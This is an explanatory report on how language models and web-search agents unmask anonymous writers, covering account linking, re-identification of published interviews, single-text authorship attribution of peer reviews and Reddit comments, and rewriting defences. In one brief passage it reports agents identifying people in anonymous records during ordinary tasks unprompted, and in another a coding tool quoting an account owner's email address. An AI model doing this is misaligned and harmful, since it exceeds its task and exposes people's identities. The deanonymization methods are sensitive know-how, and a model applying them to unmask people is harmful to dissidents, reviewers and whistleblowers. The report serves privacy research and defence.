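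There is no particular reason to expect recall to keep following a straight line. On the LinkedIn task, the model reads a shortlist of 100 candidates. As the pool grows, the right account will be missing from that list more often, and the later stages can't recover it. An attacker could lengthen the shortlist, but would then pay for the model to read more. The estimate for a million candidates is about one step beyond the measurements and fairly plausible, but the estimate for 100 million is little more than a guess.

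Every target in those tests had a match in the pool. The estimate discussed earlier of 9% recall at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match comes from the test with earlier and later Reddit comments. It is based on too few searches to be reliable.

### Agents that search the web

An attacker doesn't need a prepared pool. In other experiments, Lermen and colleagues asked an agent to identify a person from an anonymised profile. The agent was a language model that could search the web and follow up what it found. The researchers already knew who the targets were, for example because their usernames contained real names or they had posted LinkedIn links.

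| Targets | Number | Right person | Wrong person | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | About 25 | About 87 | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |

The agent identified 67% of the Hacker News users but 25% of the users seeking career advice. The researchers suggest that the career posts revealed less because many discussed software engineering in general terms and didn't mention employers or projects. The two Reddit groups are small, so their percentages are rough.

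At 90% precision, the agent still matched about 25 Hacker News profiles to the wrong people. In a real investigation, those people would have to answer for what someone else wrote.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The company had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to re-identify the 125 scientists interviewed.

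A model first picked out the 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched the research described in each. For seven interviews, the agent found a match and rated its confidence "very high". Li compared all seven with the publications and accepted six. Matching an interview to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them, but some of the six matches were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

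Other researchers have since repeated the attack on the same interviews:

- The agent built by Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of the 125 scientists.
- *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 53 in which the evidence pointed to one person or a small group.
- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, also tried all 1,250 and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%.

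These counts depend on what each team accepted as proof, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants' names to check them against. Wen and Li accepted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs. Of the 72 interviews they tested this way, 42 passed. An agent can repeat the same mistake, so passing doesn't prove a match, but the 30 failures show that a single confident answer is weak evidence.

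Li told Anthropic about the attack the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The interview script for the general workforce included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so some may have expected more protection than they got.

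To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best agents each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of these people. When the six strongest agents rated an answer as high confidence, the name was right 89% to 97% of the time. Averaged over all the agents, high-confidence answers correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor can be singled out by publications and institutions, but actors share their credits with the rest of the cast.

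These rates are too high to apply to ordinary people. Most of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, executives, professors or actors, and the interviews were based on facts from web pages that an agent could find. Wen and Li warn against using the results to estimate the risk to the general population.

### Whether the results apply to people in hiding

Most of the people in these tests weren't trying to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their success rates, even though they removed direct identifiers. They add that researchers can't check matches for people who have never revealed who they are.

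The anonymised profiles also kept details that a cautious writer would leave out, such as the names of universities, colleagues and local businesses. The people in the career-advice group are probably closer to careful pseudonymous users, and the agent identified only a quarter of them.

The split accounts share a weakness with other data grouped by user, because their owners had no reason to behave differently in the two halves. A person who opens a second account to discuss an illness or criticise an employer may avoid every subject that appears on the first. The researchers concede that people may behave differently on separate platforms, but reply that the attack works in several settings, including one that links people's professional profiles on one platform to their comments on another. This is fair evidence that the attack doesn't depend on split accounts, but none of the settings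 includes people who were trying to keep two identities apart.

The models may also have seen the test data in training. If a model remembers who wrote a comment, its success shows little about its ability to reason from clues. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit comments for memorisation and found that the models had memorised only a few common web addresses and quotations. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Reddit and Hacker News are in most training data but that LinkedIn profiles aren't. They also note that their attack improved when the models reasoned for longer, which memory alone wouldn't explain.

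The argument from reasoning is weak, because reasoning can also help a model use what it remembers. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that models' success at naming a text's author without search depends on both how much of the author's writing was in the training data and how long the model reasons. A better argument is that, in the test with earlier and later Reddit comments, the model choosing between candidates saw only lists of traits, so remembered comments would have helped it little at that stage.

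Wen and Li measured the role of memory by turning off web search. Three models still identified 15% to 28% of the 822 people, many of whom have a public profile that a model could have learned about in training. With search on, two of these models sometimes searched for a person's name before it had appeared in any result. Without search, they still identified about 80% of those people, but only 18% to 25% of the people whose names had first appeared in search results. Both memory and search therefore matter, at least for people with a public profile.

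Lermen and colleagues argue that an attack that relies partly on a model's memory still threatens the users of every platform in the training data. Whether a model identifies a writer from memory or through search and reasoning makes little difference to the writer, but it matters more for predicting who is at risk. Memory mainly exposes people who have published a lot under their own names, while search and reasoning can expose anyone whose posts match information the attacker can find.

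### Who might use these attacks, and against whom

Lermen and colleagues expect governments to use these methods to link pseudonymous accounts to dissidents, journalists and activists. Companies could connect forum posts to customer records for advertising, and criminals could write scams that mention a target's real job and hobbies. Hostile groups could pick out important employees and befriend them online. The researchers also mention stalkers, and say that abuse survivors and whistleblowers depend on anonymity.

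Research participants are among those at risk. Li notes that some of the interviewed scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and that others described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. An employer or co-author who recognised them could hold this against them. Peer reviewers face a similar risk, because an author whose paper was rejected may want to know who wrote the review.

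These users don't all need the same precision. An advertiser who links a post to the wrong customer loses little, so it can accept doubtful matches to reach more people. A newspaper that names the wrong whistleblower may face a lawsuit, so it needs further proof. A government that punishes critics may care less about mistakes than either, which makes even an inaccurate attack dangerous. In Wen and Li's experiments, an agent sometimes found the right person in its search results but chose someone else. In 81.6% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person rather than giving a vague description.

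The cost of an investigator's time used to protect most people's privacy, a protection US courts call "practical obscurity". In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (December 2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested how much of that protection remains for people whose identities they already knew. Their agent matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at one-eighteenth of the cost. It found some information that people thought they had kept private, including evidence of an affair and a home address encoded in a family's email domain.

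According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people for around $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. These ratings are better evidence of accuracy than the checks on the Anthropic interviews, because the volunteers knew the facts about themselves. Those who didn't finish reading might have given lower ratings.

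An attacker who has linked an anonymous account to a name could therefore build a dossier on that person cheaply. At $100 each, dossiers on 10,000 people would cost $1 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to particular people during ordinary tasks, although nobody had asked them to identify anyone. They did so more often when the researchers asked them to.

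## Experiments that name the author of a single text

The methods described so far compare the questioned text with other writing, such as a second text, samples from a list of candidates or pages that an agent finds on the web. A user can also paste a single unsigned text into a large language model and ask who wrote it. The model then relies on what it learned about writers from its training data, which includes much of what people have published online, instead of a comparison text.

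In April 2026, journalists noticed that AI models had begun to identify the author of a single text. Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from her unpublished political column, in an incognito chat with memory off, and the model named her. It also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review, an unpublished fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT recognised her in two of these five texts. The columnist Megan McArdle repeated the test with her own unpublished work, and identifying her from one novel chapter took 1,132 words, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

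Such tests show that a model can name the author of a single text, but not how often it fails, because the people who tried it were mostly professional writers. A reader of Piper's article suggested that the model might guess her name too readily, since she is known for asking models to guess authors. Measuring the ability requires testing many writers and counting the wrong answers.

### Texts whose authors no model could have memorised

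Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, measured in November how well models name the author of a single text, using 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time with a prompt, and no web access, tools, candidate list or writing samples. The model replied with a name, the observations behind it and a confidence level. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces rather than chat apps because, in an early run, a coding tool had quoted the account owner's email address when identifying a text the owner had written.

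To make sure that the models weren't simply remembering answers, the researchers used two kinds of text. The first kind has never been public with its author's name attached:

- 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had co-chaired the conference's programme. He ran these tests himself, and none of his co-authors saw the reviews.
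- 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files, written for 26 conferences and workshops. Four of the six, including Iyyer, are authors of the paper.

The second kind of text appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It consists of 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on computational linguistics, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The release date is safer than the knowledge cutoff that companies publish, which generally covers only the first phase of training.

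This guarantee is complete for Opus 5.5 but not for every model. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the test, has a knowledge cutoff in June 2026 and came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting texts. Its results on the private reviews are therefore the best evidence that it wasn't remembering answers, and it did better on those than on the Reddit comments or the stories. With either kind of text, a model may still know the writer's other work, which is the knowledge the experiment measures.

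### How often the models were right

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person or, for Reddit texts, the right username. Argon is a version of Google's Gemini 4, Sol is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the DeepSeek model is V4.1 Flash, the only one of the five with open weights.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
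| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Six researchers' reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Some of the scoring was lenient. A paper counted as solved if the model named any of its co-authors, and ICML answers were accepted with a shortened first name or no middle name. With exact matching, Fable's ICML score was 50.2%.

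Journal reviews came last partly because AI wrote many of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and Fable correctly named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those. It was right for 39% of the rest, and for 78% of those in this second group that came from the *Nature* family of journals.

Fable nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on Reddit, although Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart. Some of that gain may come from longer reasoning, because the researchers ran each model at its default reasoning setting, which was high for Fable and medium for Opus.

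Fable was more accurate on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Its accuracy on the Reddit comments varied little across five runs, from 29.9% to 31.1%. It gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. An attacker could discard answers that changed between runs, but almost a quarter of the consistent ones were wrong.

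### Adding a list of names

An author who wants to know who rejected their paper can often narrow the list of possible reviewers. ICML, for example, published the names of its 2020 reviewers, except those who opted out. Desai and colleagues gave Fable each of 2,000 reviews along with the 3,672 published names, and told it to choose the reviewer from among them. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%.

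The highest possible score was 84.1%, because the other reviewers weren't on the list. Fable therefore correctly named about nine in ten of the listed reviewers, choosing from thousands of people in one field. Because it was told to choose from the list, any answer it gave for an unlisted reviewer named the wrong person. These cases made up about two-thirds of its errors, and any attribution method has the same problem when the true author isn't among the candidates.

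### How far to trust a confident answer

Fable stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers on the recent public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Someone who kept only those answers would still have about four-fifths of all the correct ones, because only about 7% of the rest were right. Fable was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%.

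The threshold works less well for other models. At the same stated confidence, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Argon and Sol were right just over half the time. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but its accuracy was 5%.

At the 25% threshold, about one in eight of the strongest model's answers names the wrong person, so Desai and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that a user who relies on its confident answers will be right almost every time. They also report that only 0.3% of Fable's answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. That figure is a share of all answers, most of which were far below 80% confidence, so it isn't the error rate of the confident ones.

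The 87% also depends on how many of the texts came from writers the model could recognise. Fable confidently named the right author for about 22% of the texts and the wrong one for about 3%. If recognisable writers were ten times rarer and the model made confident mistakes on other people's texts at the same rate, only about a third of its confident answers would be right. The share might be higher, because the model may give fewer confident answers about writers it doesn't recognise, but a company that ran every anonymous complaint through a model shouldn't expect 87% of the confident answers to be right.

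### Topic, citations and style

The most obvious clue to a peer reviewer's identity is a recommendation of their own papers. Fable named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so roughly three-quarters of the reviewers it named had not cited their own work.

Topic is harder to separate from style, because a model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the problem. To measure this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on that topic, specifying that the question wasn't who had written the paper. They then compared the answers with its usual performance on the full text, and ran a similar test on journal reviews.

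| What Opus 5.5 received | Named an author of the paper (34 papers) | Named the reviewer (789 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% | Not tested |
| Title and abstract of the paper | 53% | 2% |
| Full text of the paper or review | 76% | 28% |

The title and abstract were enough to identify who wrote 18 of the 34 papers, and the full text was enough for 26. Knowledge of who works on what could therefore account for most of the successes. The researchers read the results as evidence that naming a paper's authors requires the full text, but so small a sample supports only a more modest conclusion. The full text also adds more than style, because the researchers removed names, affiliations, links and the reference list but left in the citations in the running text, the methods and the technical detail.

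Topic alone is nearly useless for identifying a reviewer, because many people could have reviewed any given paper. The reviewer's own words made identification possible, though they convey opinions and expertise as well as habits of phrasing. For example, Fable identified a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* from a self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of a debate about income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax.

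Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the title and abstract of a recent paper and asked them to pick its author from five candidates who work on the same topic. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, was right 42% of the time, and 20 graduate researchers were right 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement, but the researchers made only 100 judgments and did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. It is fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as guessing.

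Even that advantage depended on loosely matched rivals. The model's shortlist was the smallest set of names to which it gave half of its total confidence. When the rivals came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.8 names and contained the author 84% of the time. When they came from a database that matched them closely by topic, it averaged 2.8 names and contained the author 51% of the time. Picking 2.8 of the five names at random would include the author 56% of the time. So this older model could recognise a research area from an abstract, but apparently not a person within it. Fable's 76% on the ICML list is much stronger evidence that a model can tell colleagues apart.

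The models' explanations are an uncertain guide to which clues they used. Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned prior work or technical reasoning, and less often when it relied on the structure of a review. Desai and colleagues used another model with web search to check outside facts that four of the models had cited in their explanations, and found support for 96% of them. But a statement about a reviewer can be true without being the reason the model chose that name. Piper thinks the explanations she received were invented after the models had guessed. ChatGPT, for instance, said her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy for a living.

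A model that names the author of a single text has a practical drawback. The writing it compares the text with is spread through its weights, where neither side in a court case can inspect it. With a verifier that works on two texts, the court can examine both and argue about details such as punctuation.

### Asking a model whom it knows

Desai and colleagues found that a model's success depends mainly on how familiar it already is with the writer. Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers couldn't count how much of each person's writing a model was trained on. Instead, they gave the model only a name or username, asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings.

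The rating predicted well whether a model would name the writer. Among ICML reviewers, Fable named the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of the reviews by people it rated 0. Writers whom Opus 5.5 rated 1.5 or higher wrote 45% of the texts but accounted for about 90% of its correct answers. On Reddit, Opus's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how often the account had posted in the past year. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, probably because the companies train on much the same public writing.

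Fable tended to attribute a larger share of a reviewer's ICML reviews correctly when the reviewer's name appeared more often near the name of a machine learning conference in a large open collection of training text (correlation 0.31). The correlation was weaker with the reviewer's number of papers (0.13) and citations (0.11).

That helps to explain why Gloire and Mitra found almost no effect of prominence. Their models shortlisted the right person 54% of the time when the target was the paper's most published author and 52% when it was the least published. Publication counts are a poor guide to what a model has learned about an author. Their models also chose from a list of five, which is easier than recalling a name.

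More reasoning helps most with writers who are slightly familiar to the model. On comments from 19 Reddit accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. Its accuracy on very familiar accounts was about 90% at every setting. Its accuracy on unfamiliar accounts was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. The 19 accounts are a small sample, but the pattern was the same for Opus and Argon.

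Anyone can ask for such a rating of their own name. A high rating is a clear warning, but a low one does not rule out identification. On Reddit, more than half of Argon's correct answers concerned accounts it had rated below 1.5, because so many accounts had ratings that low.

### Who is exposed

Most of the Reddit users in the experiment were safe from a single question. Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once, compared with its 31% score over all comments, because the people who comment most are also the easiest to name. The number of posts a user had made in the same forum over a year made a large difference:

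| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Fable was right in all five runs on 93% of the comments by the 39 users most familiar to it, but on only one of the 281 comments by users it rated 0.

Accuracy also varied with the forum's subject. Fable named the user behind 79% of the comments in a C++ programming forum, but only 13% in a forum for anthropology questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that companies may include more programming discussion in their training data because it makes models better at coding. The researchers also chose forums where long comments are common, so a typical Reddit user who writes a line or two in a football forum is probably much harder to name than the users in this study.

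Reddit shows a username beside every comment, so naming the username reveals nothing new. The result matters because the same person might post anonymously elsewhere or from a second account. Like other tests on data grouped by user, though, this one can't show whether the model would recognise them in those posts. Linking a username to a real name takes a further step, such as the searches by web agents described earlier.

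Until recently, only famous writers seemed to be at risk. Desai and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Adewumi and colleagues and by Hicke and Mimno, in which language models identified well-known authors but struggled with less popular ones. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills responds to the journalists' tests by calling the panic over secret accounts "fake". Piper's results partly support that view, because Claude couldn't name friends of hers who had published little under their real names. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) also reported this limit but added that it might not last.

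The November results show that fame is a poor guide to whom a model can identify, though it still matters a lot for fiction. Fable named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site. It also named the author of 18% of the stories by writers with fewer than 100 ratings, and of 4% of the stories by writers without a profile there. A person who has written 500 comments about C++ isn't famous, and neither are most of the people who reviewed for ICML. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reliably identified him, although he considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. People are exposed by the amount of their writing that a model has seen, and many obscure people have written a lot.

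A model's guesses may affect people even when it names the wrong author. When Piper tested a message that a friend had posted in a private chat group, Claude named two other members of the group, both close friends of the writer. Given other passages, it named more mutual friends. She thinks this happens because friends pick up one another's writing habits. Such an answer would tell an investigator roughly where to look, and would cast suspicion on someone who hadn't written the message.

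### Anonymous peer review

Double-blind review, which hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other, did not always keep authors anonymous even before language models. LSE's *AI can crack double blind peer review* (2023), written by researchers who had trained a model to identify who wrote anonymous papers, notes that experienced people in small fields can often guess which group a submission comes from. Desai and colleagues cite work from 2003 that identified authors 40–45% of the time from their citations alone.

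The ICML result is more serious because it concerns reviewers. A review is short, has no reference list, and may recommend rejecting the work of someone with power over the reviewer's career. Identified reviewers could face retaliation, and so could people wrongly named as the reviewer. Without a candidate list, Fable failed to name the right person for 45% of the ICML reviews, and most of those failures must have been wrong names because models seldom declined to answer.

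The ICML figures may not hold for reviews written today. The reviewers of 2020 had six more years to publish before Fable's training ended, and a student who reviewed then may be an established researcher now. A new student's reviews should be harder to attribute. In the collection from six researchers, Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior from 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four from 23%. But old reviews become easier to attribute as their writers publish more, so a conference that leaked its archive could expose people who were unknown when they wrote their reviews.

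Within days of the paper's release, academics were discussing what it meant for their journals. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes a November article by Piper in the online magazine The Argument. Piper writes that anonymous peer review "does not look like it will hold up any longer", because few people could have reviewed a given article and their stylistic tics are enough to tell them apart. Weinberg was working from an earlier version of the paper, whose private reviews came from only six people. The ICML reviews, added later, support Piper's claim much better, at least for machine learning. Nobody has run the same test on philosophy journals, where reviewers may have left less writing in the training data.

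Weinberg doubts that many more reviewers will choose to sign their reviews, since signing is mostly a privilege of senior people with secure jobs. He also doubts that universities will want to depend on the self-restraint of curious authors. One reader replied that philosophy already depends on self-restraint, because papers circulate at conferences and online before submission. Reviewers who wanted to find the author nearly always could, the reader said, but many don't look because it would violate the spirit of the system. The reader was far more worried about losing the ability to write anonymously online.

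That argument is stronger for authors than for reviewers. A reviewer who looks up an author breaks a professional norm and risks embarrassment with the editor. A rejected author has a motive to identify the reviewer and can paste the review into a chatbot in private for almost nothing. Desai and colleagues spent about $2,700 on all their tests on human authors, or a few cents per answer.

Weinberg raises two alternatives, crowd-sourced review and review by AI. For the second, he cites King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), which found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Their study covers quantitative social science, and they mention two recent comparisons in medical journals that reached opposite conclusions. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, so the loss of reviewers' anonymity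 would matter less. AI review would not hide authors from the editors, who still decide what to publish.

Conferences could take a smaller step immediately and stop publishing their reviewers' names. In the ICML test, having that list raised the attacker's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

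## What protects a writer

Writers who want to stay anonymous can change a text before they post it. Once it is online, they depend on what AI companies, websites and the law let other people do with it. Researchers have mostly tested rewriting against programs that analyse style, and it seems to protect writers much better against those programs than against language models that also use the content.

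### Disguise by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether people could hide their writing style without software. The 45 volunteers supplied samples of their normal writing, then wrote one passage while trying to hide their style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They were not professional writers, knew nothing of stylometry and spent little time on the task.

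The attribution programs of the time did no better than chance on the disguised passages. The imitations fooled them up to 67% of the time, depending on the program. Translating a text by machine into another language and back takes no skill, but it did little to hide the author.

The volunteers had to keep up the disguise for only a few hundred words, while someone who posts every week has to keep it up for years. The researchers also chose the subjects, so the volunteers couldn't give themselves away by returning to a favourite topic.

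### Rewriting with differential privacy

Later researchers wanted software to do the disguising, ideally with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, a framework developed for databases, offers one. A rewriting program satisfies it if, for any two input texts x and x′ and any output z:

P(z | x) ≤ e^ε × P(z | x′)

With a small ε, the output reveals little about which text went in. At ε = 0 it reveals nothing, and at ε = 1 one text can be at most about 2.7 times as likely as another to produce any given output.

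DP-Prompt, a 2023 method, applies differential privacy to paraphrasing by a language model. The model scores every possible next token and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T). T is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. If the scores are kept within a range of width Δ, changing the input text can change any token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). For a paraphrase of n tokens, this gives ε = 2nΔ/T.

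The formula also explains the loss of quality. Keeping ε at 10 for a 100-token text, with scores in a range of width 10, requires a temperature of 200. The highest-scoring token is then only 5% more probable than the lowest-scoring one, so the output is close to a random string of words. Even this guarantee is weak, because at ε = 10 an output can be 22,000 times as probable from one text as from another.

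In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between hiding a writer's identity and preserving meaning, using blog posts by ten people and Google reviews by nine. At ε = 25, the strictest setting they tried, a classifier could hardly tell the bloggers apart, but the posts were unreadable. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 41 to 8,770. At ε = 100 the posts kept more of their meaning, but the classifier recognised their authors almost as well as it had from the originals.

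### Removing a writer's style

Khan and colleagues' own method does not provide the guarantee. It uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to describe the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in five texts by an author. The model then rewrites each text with instructions to suppress those habits and keep the meaning.

The attacks used DeBERTa and BERT classifiers trained on the writers' original texts and run on the rewritten ones. In the table, F1 measures how well the classifier identified the author. Similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, where 1 means no measurable change in meaning.

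| Rewriting method | Blog F1 | Blog similarity | Review F1 | Review similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 25 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 100 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Llama, told to write neutrally | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama, with the author's style profile | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
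| MiniCPM, with the author's style profile | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

Rewriting with the style profile lowered F1 by 61% on the blogs and 73% on the reviews, and the rewrites read smoothly. The profile itself contributed little, since the same model did about as well when told only to write in a neutral style. Rewrites by MiniCPM, a different small model, kept more of the meaning but hid the author much less.

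Rewriting a text to hide its author can make it duller and change its meaning slightly, as when one blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". An attacker can also retrain a classifier on rewritten texts. When the researchers did this with the review classifier, its F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.35, still less than half its score on the originals.

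### Hiding among similar writers

Universities that want to share student writing for research have a different problem, because the texts must still sound like students. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, built a system that moves each post towards the style of a group:

1. Language models reduce the post to a summary of its content and a template of its structure.
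2. The system finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five sets, so that no student's posts appear in more than one set.
3. A language model writes five versions of the post, each using one set as its guide to style.
4. The system averages the five versions' style embeddings, adds random noise and keeps the version closest to the result.

The researchers tested it on questions from a US university's forums, posts from Stanford's online courses and questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Three attacks used other posts by every author to rank all the authors as possible sources of a rewritten post. Two of them, including LUAR, compared embeddings, and the third was a logistic regression on counted features. All three did worse on the rewritten posts than on the originals in every collection, and LUAR's performance fell the most.

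Rewriting the posts lost little useful content. Classifiers trained on the rewritten posts to judge things like a student's confusion scored at most 1.8 points lower than those trained on the originals. On the university posts, DP-Prompt and some simpler methods hid authors better but lost more of the student style.

The system doesn't remove names or other identifying details, and Li and colleagues don't claim a formal privacy guarantee. It also keeps some of each author's style by design, so it suits a university releasing data better than a whistleblower. In a blind comparison with three other methods, 24 students judged its rewrites closer to the original writer's style about two-thirds of the time or more.

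### Protecting a whole account

A rewriter usually works on one text at a time, but an attacker can collect everything an account has posted. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment on unmodified Reddit comments, in which the attacker placed the right author among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16. A habit too faint to identify a writer from one rewritten comment can therefore identify them when it recurs across 16.

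Their system generates several versions of each text and discards the half closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest by their effect on the whole collection, using this score, where lower is better:

score = α × similarity to the account's other texts − (1 − α) × similarity to the most similar other accounts

Suppose α is 0.5. A version that leaves the account's two halves 0.80 similar to each other and 0.60 similar to other people's accounts scores 0.10. A version with similarities of 0.70 and 0.75 scores −0.025. The system chooses the second version, which scores lower because the account's halves are less similar to each other and more similar to other people's accounts.

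In tests with 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers, this method protected accounts better than earlier rewriting methods as the number of texts per account grew. The attacker in most of these tests compared rewritten texts only with other rewritten texts. In a harder test with journalists, the attacker tried to match a journalist's original articles to rewritten tweets, or original tweets to rewritten articles. The method also needs texts from many other accounts to hide each account among, so a website could apply it more easily than a single user.

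### When the attacker reads the content

A defence can fool a style classifier without hiding anything from a reader. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) rewrote one essay, Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, using translation, paraphrase, an invented persona and character changes, alone and in combination, then had stylometric classifiers choose between three possible authors. Character changes, which included invisible characters inside words and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, worked best. Dilworth concedes that routine text cleaning would undo them. They also leave the essay's argument unchanged, and almost nobody else's posts contain such characters, so they could help identify the writer.

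Even a better rewriter keeps facts that can identify the writer if it preserves the meaning of the text. Suppose someone posts, "I quit pacemaker firmware after 15 years and now keep bees in Tromsø." The rewriter can change the rhythm, punctuation and vocabulary, but it must keep the pacemakers, the bees and Tromsø. Lermen and colleagues used details like these to link accounts, yet researchers usually score a rewrite higher for preserving them. Testing a rewrite against LUAR or a function-word classifier shows little about how much of this evidence is left.

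Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text hides its author from the language models that had named authors from single texts. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the style less identifiable and keep the content. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to identify who wrote each original and each rewrite. The table gives the percentage they got right, averaged over the two rewrites.

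| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

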